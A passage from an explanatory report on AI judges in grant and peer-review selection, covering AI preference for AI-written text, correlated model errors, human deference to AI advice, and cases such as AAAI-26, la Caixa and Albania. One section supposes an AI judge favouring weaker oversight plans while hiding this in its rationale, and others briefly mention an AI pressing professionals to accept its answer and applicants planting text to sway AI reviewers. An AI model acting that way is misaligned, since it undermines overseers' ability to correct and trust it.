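Leniency can't explain the results at Kavli IPMU, though. The human reviewers there thought the AI-written plans were as good as the human ones, and the AI reviewers raised only the scores of the AI-written plans. Leniency also wouldn't make a judge prefer the weaker of two papers, as Li and colleagues' reviewer apparently often did. A better explanation for the disagreement between studies is that Sharma and colleagues mostly looked at human research with some AI phrasing, while the other experiments used text written entirely by AI. The preference may be small for edited text and large for a complete AI draft.

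### Why the preference is hard to remove

One proposed cause is familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that AI judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next word is easy for the model to predict. Models from different developers learn from much of the same material, so one model's prose is probably fairly predictable to another. That would also explain why Claude and ChatGPT did not favour their own developer.

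The usual corrections don't address an AI judge's preference for AI-written text. Laurito and colleagues swapped the order of the options, and Liu and colleagues used a uniform template, but the preference remained in both studies. More comparisons or a panel of models wouldn't help either if all the verdicts favour AI-written text.

A funder could try to rank human and AI proposals separately, but it would need to know which were which. A perfect score on 32 proposals is weak evidence that a model could tell them apart in general, especially once applicants mix their own writing with an AI's. A more practical check is to have an AI rewrite a sample of past proposals and compare the scores of the two versions. If the scores differ by more than the typical gap between a winner and a loser, the ranking depends too much on who did the writing.

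### How applicants adapt

If AI judges reward AI prose, applicants will use AI to write. Once everybody does so, nobody gains an advantage, but anyone who writes without AI falls behind. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of access to the best models a "gate tax" on people who want a fair hearing. Some authors have also tried to influence AI reviewers through the documents they submit, and researchers have shown that this can work.

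AI use is already common in American grant applications. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied grant proposals to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields. Their data covered about 5,700 confidential submissions from two large universities and 131,000 public awards. They estimated AI use by comparing the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from 2021 and in AI rewrites of those 2021 abstracts. Use rose sharply from 2023, and abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and one in which AI had altered roughly 10–15% of the text.

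They also measured each abstract's distinctiveness as its distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. Awards with heavy AI use (the 75th percentile) ranked lower in distinctiveness than those with light use (the 25th), by about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH. These figures compare each scientist's AI-heavy projects with the same scientist's other projects, so they don't just reflect differences between scientists who use AI more and those who use it less.

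The heavier AI users' ideas seem to have been closer to earlier awards, rather than just their wording being more uniform. When Qian and colleagues had an AI rewrite old abstracts without changing the science, the abstracts' average distinctiveness hardly changed. The AI may have suggested safer ideas, or scientists may turn to AI for projects that are already routine, but we can't tell which from the study.

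At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher, but at NSF there was no clear relationship. NIH projects with heavier AI use also produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, with no clear increase in highly cited ones.

As far as the researchers know, both agencies rely on human reviewers, so the NIH result doesn't show that AI judges prefer AI text. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may reward incremental projects that are easy to carry out, and that AI helps applicants fit that template. If so, applicants can already gain by making their proposals more like last year's winners. An AI judge that favours familiar topics, as the one in the ICLR study did, would give them another reason to do so.

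Funders' rules may slow this down. According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), NIH said in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, though it allows limited help from AI. NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require it. Both policies depend largely on applicants' honesty, since an agency can't easily prove how much of a proposal an AI wrote.

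### When many funders use the same judge

An applicant rejected by one funder can usually try another, where a reviewer may like the plain prose that the first reviewer disliked. This protection weakens if the funders all use the same AI judge.

Suppose 1,000 good proposals each go to five funders, and each funder wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the funders' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given proposal is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so about two of the 1,000 are rejected everywhere. If all five funders use the same AI judge, and it always gives the same verdict on the same proposal, the 300 it wrongly rejects are rejected everywhere.

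Five different AI models can still share a preference. Suppose five funders each use a different model to judge the same 1,000 good proposals, and 200 of these are in a plain style that all the models mark down. Each model rejects 90% of those 200 and 15% of the other 800, and its errors are otherwise independent of the other models' errors. Each funder still wrongly rejects 300 proposals, but about 118 proposals now fail with all five.

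| Who judges for the five funders | Wrong rejections in total | Good proposals that fail everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent judges | 1,500 | 2 |
| Five AI models with a shared preference | 1,500 | 118 |
| One AI judge | 1,500 | 300 |

A shared judge could shut more people out of funding even if it were much more accurate. If it wrongly rejected only 10% of good proposals, wrong rejections would fall from 1,500 to 500, but 100 good proposals would still be rejected by all five funders. A weak proposal that the judge wrongly accepts can also win money from all five. Human reviewers share prejudices too, so it is optimistic to assume that they would reject only two good proposals everywhere.

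Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. Funders that all buy the best available models may therefore get less varied judgments than they expect.

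Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. This figure overstates the harm, because judges that agree on who is unqualified will also reject the same people, and perfect judges would all have picked the same quarter of applicants and excluded the rest.

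*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) shows both effects in another hiring experiment, which tested ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. After post-training, the models matched applicants' skills to jobs better but were 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

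However, Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a shared algorithm benefits job applicants on average, because those with several offers can choose among them and firms still hire about as many people. Grant applicants could benefit in a similar way if each may accept only one grant. Grants that winners turned down would go to the next proposals on each funder's list, which would help applicants just below the cutoff but not those the judge ranked near the bottom.

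### When the proposals are about AI

A judge may have a stake in the result when it chooses among plans for training or overseeing AI systems, because the winning plan could affect the judge itself or its successors. The nearest evidence is indirect, since neither of the following studies asked a model to choose among plans for overseeing AI. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same developer, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. Liu and colleagues found no such favouritism towards models from the judge's own developer when the judge assessed research plans. The remaining concerns rest on argument. A judge might rank a plan too low without any self-interest, because a plan designed to catch a mistake that the judge also makes could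 look pointless to it. A model that had acquired a preference for weaker oversight could also favour weaker plans, and might not reveal this in its written rationale. Using a judge from another developer would be only a partial safeguard, since accurate models tend to make the same mistakes whoever built them.

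## What happens when a person has to approve the AI's pick?

Many organisations that worry about an AI judge's errors plan to have a person approve its recommendations. This helps only if the person notices when the AI is wrong. In the most relevant experiment, people screening contest entries rejected far more of the entries that an AI had advised against. Adding a written rationale made them follow the AI slightly more often but did not improve their decisions. Experiments in hiring and data checking also found that people follow bad advice. Most suggested remedies have not been tested on proposals, and one made the problem worse when researchers tried it on another task.

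### The MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly contests for technology that addresses social problems. Its staff reject about half of the entries in a first screening, before outside judges choose finalists and a panel picks the winners. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied the first screening in 2024. They drew 48 entries at random from the 531 submitted to a contest on access to health care, and asked 228 people to pass or fail some of them each. Together, these people made 3,002 decisions.

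The researchers counted 72 of the screeners as experts because they worked or judged for MIT Solve or had another connection with it. The other 156 were 113 business undergraduates and 43 students and recent graduates from a leadership programme.

Each person screened entries under two of three conditions: no advice, a bare recommendation, and the same recommendation with a rationale of up to about 200 words. The recommendation showed whether the AI would pass or fail the entry on each of five criteria. A timer counted down from 2.5 minutes for each entry. Everybody could open the full entry and an AI-written summary of it, so even people without advice had a little help from AI.

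The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It judged whether each entry was complete and intelligible, had at least a prototype, addressed the contest's question, depended on technology, and was good enough to merit outside review. It was prompted to reject any entry that did not clearly meet the criterion. An entry passed only if the model gave it at least a 75% chance of meeting each criterion. The researchers call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and chose it because the organisers wanted to remove more than half of the entries. The AI passed 20 of the 48 entries (42%).

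| | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners passed the entry | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Screeners agreed with the AI | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI passed the entry | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when the AI failed the entry | 38% | 60% | 65% |

The 54% agreement in the first column is close to the roughly 46% expected by chance from two judges with these pass rates. The screeners and the AI therefore differed considerably on what should pass, and the advice removed much of the difference.

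Screeners took about as long with the AI's advice as without it. In the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat*, Boussioux notes that the reason for bringing in AI was to speed up the review.

### Facts and opinions

MIT Solve's regular screeners regard the criteria on the prototype, the contest's question and the role of technology as objective, and those on completeness and overall quality as subjective. The AI failed 11 entries on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones. The next table shows how often people passed the entries in each group.

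| The AI's verdict | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 76% | 56% | 45% |

When the AI failed an entry on subjective grounds, screeners were 20 percentage points more likely to fail it if they saw only the recommendation and 32 points more likely if they also saw the rationale. When the grounds were objective, adding the rationale made no further difference. Screeners can check for themselves whether an entry includes a prototype, but a claim that an entry isn't worth a reviewer's time is much harder to check. Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners relied on the AI's reasons instead of looking further.

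The screeners did not approve everything the AI recommended. Without advice, screeners disagreed with the AI in 76% of decisions on the subjective rejections, and the rationale reversed only about two in five of those disagreements.

Requiring two people to agree before rejecting an entry can give much less protection if both have read the same AI's opinion, even if they only partly defer to it. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each entry independently and discuss it if they disagree. Suppose instead that an entry fails only if both reject it, as at la Caixa. If they decided independently at the average rates above, two screeners without advice would reject about 6% of the entries that the AI failed on subjective grounds. They would reject 19% if they saw the bare recommendation, and 31% if they also saw the rationale.

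Lane and colleagues propose letting the AI filter entries on objective criteria before people see them. The results only modestly support this. People without AI advice passed 41% of the entries that the AI failed on those criteria, so they often disagreed with it even on criteria meant to be objective. The people may have been wrong, but an organisation would need to find that out before letting the AI reject entries without human review.

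### Experts and students

Lane and colleagues found no clear difference in how much the AI's rejections influenced experts and students, though one would expect experts to resist bad advice better. On subjective rejections, a recommendation without a rationale made experts about 12 points more likely to fail an entry and students about 23 points more likely. With a rationale, the increases were about 27 and 34 points. The experts may have been somewhat more resistant, but differences of this size could be due to chance.

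When the AI recommended passing an entry, giving a rationale raised the non-experts' pass rate by about 16 points and the experts' by only 3. According to Boussioux, experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically but still agreed with most of them.

The experts in this study knew how MIT Solve chooses entries, but they didn't necessarily know much about medicine. People with deeper knowledge of the subject may do better. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on diagnosing skin cancer in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Contest screeners may learn less from experience about when to distrust the AI, because they rarely find out what became of a rejected entry, whereas clinicians often find out later whether a diagnosis was right.

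### Did the advice improve the decisions?

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported that people given AI recommendations, with or without a rationale, outperformed people working alone, and that the rationale brought no further improvement. In the newest version of the paper, however, only recommendations without a rationale improve decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that the rationales ended up "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning entries that screeners rejected but an expert panel would have advanced.

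The versions probably differ because they measure quality differently. *The Narrative AI Advantage* uses ratings that MIT Solve judges gave the entries in a separate exercise, and compares the average for entries that screeners passed with the average for those they failed. Better screening should produce a larger gap. The table shows the gaps in rating points, calculated from the study's regression results.

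| What the judges rated | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the contest | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

By this measure, both kinds of advice helped. The newest version instead counts right and wrong decisions. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, four experts provided the benchmark, and each screening decision was classified as correct, a false acceptance or a false rejection.

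A made-up example shows how one measure can change while the other stays the same. Suppose the panel would advance six of ten entries, the "good" ones. Without advice, a screener passes five good entries and three weak ones, and rejects one good and one weak. That makes four errors, and good entries are 62.5% of those passed and 50% of those rejected. With a rationale, the screener becomes stricter, passing three good entries and one weak one, and rejecting three good and three weak. Good entries are now 75% of those passed and still 50% of those rejected, so the gap between the two percentages doubles. The screener still makes four errors, but three are now false rejections instead of one.

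In both versions, adding a rationale to a recommendation brings no benefit. The versions differ on whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice. For an organisation that has to pass or fail each entry, the newer measure is more useful because it counts the good entries that screeners rejected. But it depends on the opinions of only four people, and another panel might have advanced different entries.

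### When following the AI is useful

People can agree with an AI more often because they accept its good corrections or because they accept its bad ones. Automation bias is a problem only in the second case. If a reviewer overlooked a missing prototype and changes the verdict after the AI points it out, the reviewer has used the advice well.

The next table illustrates the difference with 100 imaginary entries. The AI is right on 70 of them, and a screener working alone is right on 60. The two make their mistakes independently. The agreement figures match those from MIT Solve, but the rest are invented.

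| | No advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that the advice corrects | – | 14 | 11 |
| Right decisions that the advice spoils | – | 5 | 10 |
| Agreement with the AI | 54 | 73 | 75 |
| Right decisions | 60 | 69 | 61 |

Agreement is nearly the same in the last two columns, but the bare recommendation produces nine more right decisions than no advice, while the rationale produces only one more. An organisation that monitors only how often its staff override the AI would see almost no difference between the two. It needs to know how often staff override the AI when the AI is wrong. The MIT Solve researchers call these "productive overrides" and conclude that rationales suppress them because people read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry.

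*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research that found both too much and too little trust in machines. A 2015 study found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall. Other studies found the opposite tendency, especially when the algorithm had already proved better. In a 2021 study, people relied on a system more and made more errors if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

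Explanations may not help people tell good AI advice from bad, though many researchers hoped they would. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 study from the University of Washington and Microsoft in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, paper after paper has found that explanations don't reduce over-reliance. DHInsights (2026) reported on a *Nature Medicine* study in which doctors and laypeople judged images of skin lesions. In some situations, adding an explanation did more harm than giving a prediction alone.

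The reasons an LLM gives may not describe what led to its verdict, so a reader who finds no fault in them has not necessarily checked the verdict.

### How far the results carry over

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. A stronger one would probably give wrong advice less often, which would make deferring to it less harmful. But it might also write more convincing rationales for its remaining mistakes, so the overall effect is uncertain.

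The AI was also deliberately strict, while the screeners tended to give entries the benefit of the doubt. That may be why its advice mostly led them to reject more entries. An AI with a lenient prompt might have led them to pass too many.

The time limit probably mattered too. A programme officer with a day for each difficult case may check more than a student with 2.5 minutes and a small payment or course credit at stake. But short readings are realistic for early screening. An officer would need about 28 hours to check the 680 proposals left off la Caixa's list at 2.5 minutes each, or 113 hours at ten minutes each.

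The large number of decisions also makes the evidence look broader than it is. About 62 people judged each of the 48 entries, so the experiment measured reactions to those entries quite precisely. But the results for subjective rejections depend on only 17 entries in one health contest, and proposals from another field could give different results.

### Hiring and data checking

Two experiments tested the same behaviour with many more people. Neither involved technical proposals, so they are better evidence about deference in general than about how much deference a funder should expect.

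Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job applicants for 16 occupations. Each person saw five résumés for a job and picked three applicants to interview. Four were equally qualified men, two white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was less qualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves to control the bias in them.

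Wilson and colleagues found that people chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the AI moderately favoured one group, people did too. When it recommended applicants of only one race, people followed its picks in up to about 90% of cases, whether it favoured white or non-white applicants. Even people who considered the advice poor or unimportant sometimes followed its bias.

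The four main applicants were equally qualified, so people could follow the AI without choosing a worse applicant. The advice acted as a tie-breaker, and the harm was visible only in the pattern across many choices. Proposals near a funding cutoff are also hard to tell apart. If an AI always favoured well-known institutions among them, an officer could find each recommendation reasonable and still approve a biased list.

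Human approval is already common in hiring. The study's lead author, Kyra Wilson, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington. In the experiment, human review reduced a severe bias only slightly.

Beck and colleagues used a task with clear right answers. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports and asked them to check whether an AI had extracted the correct greenhouse gas emissions. Each person checked ten figures, accepting each one or marking it as wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, whether people who marked an error also had to type the correct value, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

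People's attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted their performance better than age or other demographic factors did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted wrong figures more often. Making staff more sceptical might not help, because sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work. But the result does suggest that an organisation shouldn't have only enthusiasts check its AI.

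### Which remedies have evidence

Withholding the AI's rationale is easy to do and has the best support, since people in the MIT Solve experiment made better decisions when they saw the recommendation without it. But it does not remove deference, because the recommendation by itself still raised rejections on subjective grounds by 20 points. Staff may also need reasons to give applicants feedback or answer complaints. An organisation could release the rationale after the officer has recorded a decision, though the experiment did not test this.

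People could also judge the proposal before they see the AI's view. Several MIT Solve screeners suggested this in interviews. Lane and colleagues didn't test it, but they think it could reduce the AI's influence, though it would take more time and effort. It also gives the organisation a record of what the person thought without the AI, which Stanford Impact Labs gets by running its usual review first.

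A reviewer who judges first must still decide how much weight to give the AI's view afterwards. Suppose the reviewer and the AI are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions where either answer is equally likely. If their errors are independent, they are right about 84% of the time when they agree. If they always agree because both rely on the same misleading paragraph, they are still right only 70% of the time.

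Nour ITS (2026), in *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse*, reports on MIT research in which people mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. One of the researchers told MIT IDE, an institute that studies the digital economy, about an earlier experiment in which people also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. That suggests showing officers only the AI's confident recommendations, if the organisation has checked that this confidence is reliable. The 75% scores at MIT Solve would not qualify, because the researchers there warn that they are not true probabilities. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes a model meant to identify in advance when AI help will improve or reduce a team's accuracy.

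The MIT Solve researchers also propose showing the case for and against each proposal, according to Okoone. This would at least stop the screener from reading only reasons to reject. But the experiment did not test this, and an LLM can write a fluent case for either side of almost anything. People might choose the side they already preferred. Questioning the AI directly is also risky. The D^3 Institute at Harvard cites research in which professionals tried to validate an AI's output and it responded by trying to persuade them to accept its answer.

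Seeding means placing known errors among the AI's recommendations to see whether people catch them. *Bias in the Loop* tested something close to this by making the AI's first three figures wrong. In the paper's newest version, these early errors had no meaningful effect on performance, so encountering a few mistakes does not seem to be enough to make people more careful. Telling people afterwards which errors they missed might work better, but the experiment did not vary this.

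Seeding is more useful for measuring how well people check. A funder could take 20 past proposals that its experts had rated highly, mark them as AI rejections and mix them into an officer's list. If the officer overturned eight of those rejections, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, although with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. Past proposals are safer than current ones because no real applicant would lose a grant if the officer missed a test case.

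There is little evidence that rewarding accuracy helps. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* had no consistent effect, and Beck and colleagues describe earlier results on such payments as mixed. Stanford HAI reports more hopeful research, which suggests that people over-rely on AI less when checking its output is easier or more worthwhile. A funder would also struggle to decide what to reward, because most proposals have no known right answer. Paying officers to agree with a later panel would mainly teach them to predict the panel's decisions.

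More time should help if people defer because they are rushed. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which limited time made people stick more closely to an AI's suggestion. The MIT Solve experiment used the same time limit throughout, so we can't tell from it how much a longer limit would have changed the results.

The hiring study tested a different kind of preparation by having some people take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and status, before they screened résumés. This could make them 13% more likely to choose applicants who went against the usual stereotypes. The test targets one specific bias and has no obvious equivalent for an AI's preference for familiar topics or polished prose.

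In *Bias in the Loop*, people who had to type the correct value whenever they marked an AI error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Accepting the AI's figure took one step, while correcting it took two.

Funding offices could easily create the same problem. If an officer must write a justification to override the AI but only sign to approve its list, approving is easier. An organisation that wants written reasons could ask for them on a random sample of decisions, including approvals, so that agreeing with the AI is no less work than disagreeing.

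## What have organisations that use AI in selection found?

Few organisations have used AI in a real selection and published what happened. The AI conference AAAI-26 let an AI comment on papers but not score them, and reviewers and authors mostly liked its comments. The "la Caixa" Foundation uses AI models to flag weak proposals, which people then reject or keep, and this filter removes about a tenth of proposals. Neither organisation has let an AI pick the winners. Albania promised the most by making an AI system a minister in charge of public tenders, but in November 2026 its government was only about to start building the software for the job.

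### Comments without a vote

AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited more than 28,000 committee members to handle them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. Senior committee members could read its review when deciding which papers advanced to a second phase, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to it.

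The system examined each paper in five passes, covering its story (the problem and the claimed advance), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Staff inspected the output for the first 30% of papers before running the rest. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating use of its models.

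To measure how well the system finds flaws, the researchers had an LLM insert errors into papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. Another model judged whether the AI's review pointed out the error. Reviews generated with a single request identified 336 of the 783 errors (43%), and reviews from the full system identified 500 (64%).

| Where the error was | Single request | Full system |
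|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

Looking for one kind of problem at a time helped, as it did in the EPSRC test with planted defects. The system did worst on significance, which matters a lot when choosing between two sound papers. The pass devoted to significance found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review left some of these out and mentioned only 45%.

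The benchmark measures sensitivity but not specificity. Every test paper contained a planted error, and the researchers counted only whether the review found it. They did not count how many of its other complaints were wrong, so a review that objected to everything would have done very well.

The researchers also surveyed authors and committee members, who gave 5,834 responses rating individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine qualities. The table shows the five qualities on which AI reviews led by the most and the three on which they scored lower.

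| Quality | AI rating minus human rating |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising new points | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

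About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 20% did not.

### Why a popular reviewer might choose badly

Some of the AI's lead may come from who answered the survey. The survey was voluntary, and the 2,009 responses about AI reviews covered at most 9% of the AI's reviews. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly than committee members do, this difference would make the human reviews look worse.

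Authors also preferred the AI more strongly than committee members did. They had a reason to, since a human review came with a rating that could get their paper rejected and the AI's review did not. They might have liked the AI less if it had rejected most of their papers.

A more basic problem is that someone must still weigh the faults the AI finds. Suppose it finds twelve small problems in one paper and only one in another, but that one invalidates the main result. Both reviews could be accurate and helpful, and somebody would still have to see that the second paper is worse. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. They also complained that it dwelt on minor issues.

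About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These answers suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things. That is a good reason to use both, but it doesn't help an organisation decide which should prevail when they disagree.

Only 14% of committee members reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The true influence could be larger, since people in the hiring experiment sometimes followed the AI's advice even when they had a low opinion of it. Every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group for estimating how many decisions the reviews changed. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* also announced an AI summary of the reviews and discussion for senior committee members in the second phase.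 A summary can affect a decision by leaving things out, but the survey covered only the reviews.

### What other conferences tried

Biswas led a randomised experiment at NeurIPS in 2026 to provide the missing comparison group. For each paper, a participating reviewer works without an LLM, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, then assess the reviews without knowing which method was used. This should give a much better estimate than the AAAI-26 survey of whether AI help improves reviews, but it won't show whether the conference accepts better papers as a result.

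Other conference projects keep AI further from the decision. NeurIPS also offered authors feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, the system that Jayaram and colleagues tested, but reviewers and chairs could not see the feedback. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a tool that flags possibly weak reviews for language technology conferences, so it assesses reviews rather than papers.

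### La Caixa's filter

Funders have been cautious too. In the five case studies in the handbook by Newman-Griffis and colleagues, only la Caixa uses AI to judge proposals before the funding decision. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for example, uses machine learning to match reviewers to proposals.

Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe la Caixa's filter, which consists of three small language models specialised in biomedical text. The foundation trained the models on the full text of past proposals and their reviewers' scores, on a scale of 1 to 8. Each model puts a new proposal in the bottom, middle or top class, but doesn't write a review. In 2023, the bottom class was for proposals like past ones that had scored below 5.54. The filter flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom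 class.

Two experts who have served on earlier selection committees then look at each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, it goes to full peer review. If each expert recognised a wrongly flagged proposal 70% of the time and their errors were independent, at least one would send it to full review 91% of the time. If both had to agree, it would go to full review 49% of the time.

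In practice, the rule probably gives less protection than that, because both experts know what kind of project usually wins and may miss the same unusual proposals. At a workshop, the experts worried that the filter would pick up the biases of a small group of reviewers who return every year.

### The trial that could reveal mistakes

Like Stanford Impact Labs, la Caixa first tested its AI without letting it affect any applications. During the 2022 call, it ran the filter alongside its normal process, so every flagged proposal still got full peer review. The filter flagged 116 of the 546 proposals. The experts chose to keep 30 of those, so the foundation would have rejected the other 86.

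One of those 86 proposals won funding, although both experts had agreed to discard it. It was unlike the projects that usually win, and its peer reviewers disagreed about it, partly because its impact seemed too local. None of the 30 rescued proposals won, so only one of the 116 flagged proposals did. With a success rate of about 5%, 116 proposals picked at random would have included about six winners. The filter was much better than chance at finding weak proposals, but the foundation's claim in Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* that the filter removes only those with "no chance of being finally selected" is too strong.

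The foundation also gave the experts 13 proposals that the filter had not flagged, and told them that the list included some unflagged proposals. Both experts agreed to discard one of the 13, which also went on to win funding. Human reviewers can thus make false rejections too, especially when they know that most of the proposals are supposed to be bad. Some experts suggested not telling reviewers that the AI had flagged a proposal. The foundation objected that reviewers would then have to review each proposal fully, which would defeat the purpose of a quick check.

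### What a 38% rescue rate means

The foundation began using the filter for real in 2023. The table also includes the 2025 round, which Nature reported.

| | 2022 (trial) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by the models | 116 | 98 | 122 |
| Rescued by an expert | 30 (26%) | 35 (36%) | 46 (38%) |
| Rejected without peer review | 86 (in theory) | 63 | 76 |

In 2025, the foundation sent the other 638 proposals to peer review and funded 34 of them.

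The 38% rescue rate shows that the experts did not simply approve the models' choices. Because one doubtful expert is enough to rescue a proposal, each expert may have disagreed with the models less than 38% of the time. If the two experts judged independently, each would need to doubt only 21% of the flagged proposals, since 1 − 0.79² is about 0.38.

The models were mostly right even about the proposals that the experts rescued, at least as predictors of what the foundation's reviewers would think, so they weren't wrong about 38% of the proposals they flagged. The experts rescued 65 proposals in 2022 and 2023. Only one reached the interview stage, compared with about ten that would have done so if the 65 had been chosen at random, and none won funding. Some of the 65 might still have produced excellent research.

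The rescue rate gives no direct information about the 76 proposals that both experts rejected in 2025. In the trial, one rejected proposal in 86 turned out to be a winner. At that rate, the 139 proposals that the foundation rejected this way in 2023 and 2025 would include one or two that would otherwise have won, but one case is far too few for a reliable estimate. The foundation could get a better estimate by sending a random sample of rejected proposals to peer review every year, without telling the reviewers which ones had been rejected.

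### Whether the filter is worth it

The filter saves less work than one would expect. Three experts read each proposal under full review, so removing 76 proposals in 2025 saved 228 readings, or 11% of the total. But two experts had to check each of the 122 flagged proposals, which added 244 shorter readings. The net saving depends on how long those checks take. If each takes a quarter as long as a full reading, the filter saves the equivalent of 167 full readings, or about 8% of the total.

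Many experts in the trial doubted that this was worthwhile for a programme of this size. Some suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening. The foundation rejected that idea because around 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature. It argues that any reduction helps reviewers, and that larger programmes could benefit more. It told Nature that good reviewers are hard to find and that some had complained about the quality of the proposals they received.

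The foundation could not use the same method in its innovation programme because it had too few past proposals, and their structure and criteria varied too much. Training such a filter requires several years of similar, consistently scored proposals. An LLM that follows written criteria doesn't need this training, but the funder still needs past decisions to test it on.

The foundation's own data also suggest that these models would be bad at choosing the winners. In 2020, the finalists in each field moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the written reviews and the interviews. A random shuffle would have moved them by an average of 3.97 places. The written scores were almost useless for predicting how the finalists would rank after their interviews, and a model trained on those scores is unlikely to do much better. That isn't a problem for a filter that removes only the weakest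 proposals.

The consultancy Technopolis Group cites a 2026 study by Nagarajappa and colleagues of a national funding programme in India. The study found that automated screening could exclude promising proposals before any expert saw them. Technopolis adds that the decisive choices in a competitive call often concern proposals in the middle of the range. A filter like la Caixa's leaves those choices to people.

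### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government promised to go much further. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of the cabinet. Diella had started in January as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents from a government website. According to Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025), Rama planned to let it make all decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. He said this would make tenders "100-percent corruption-free".

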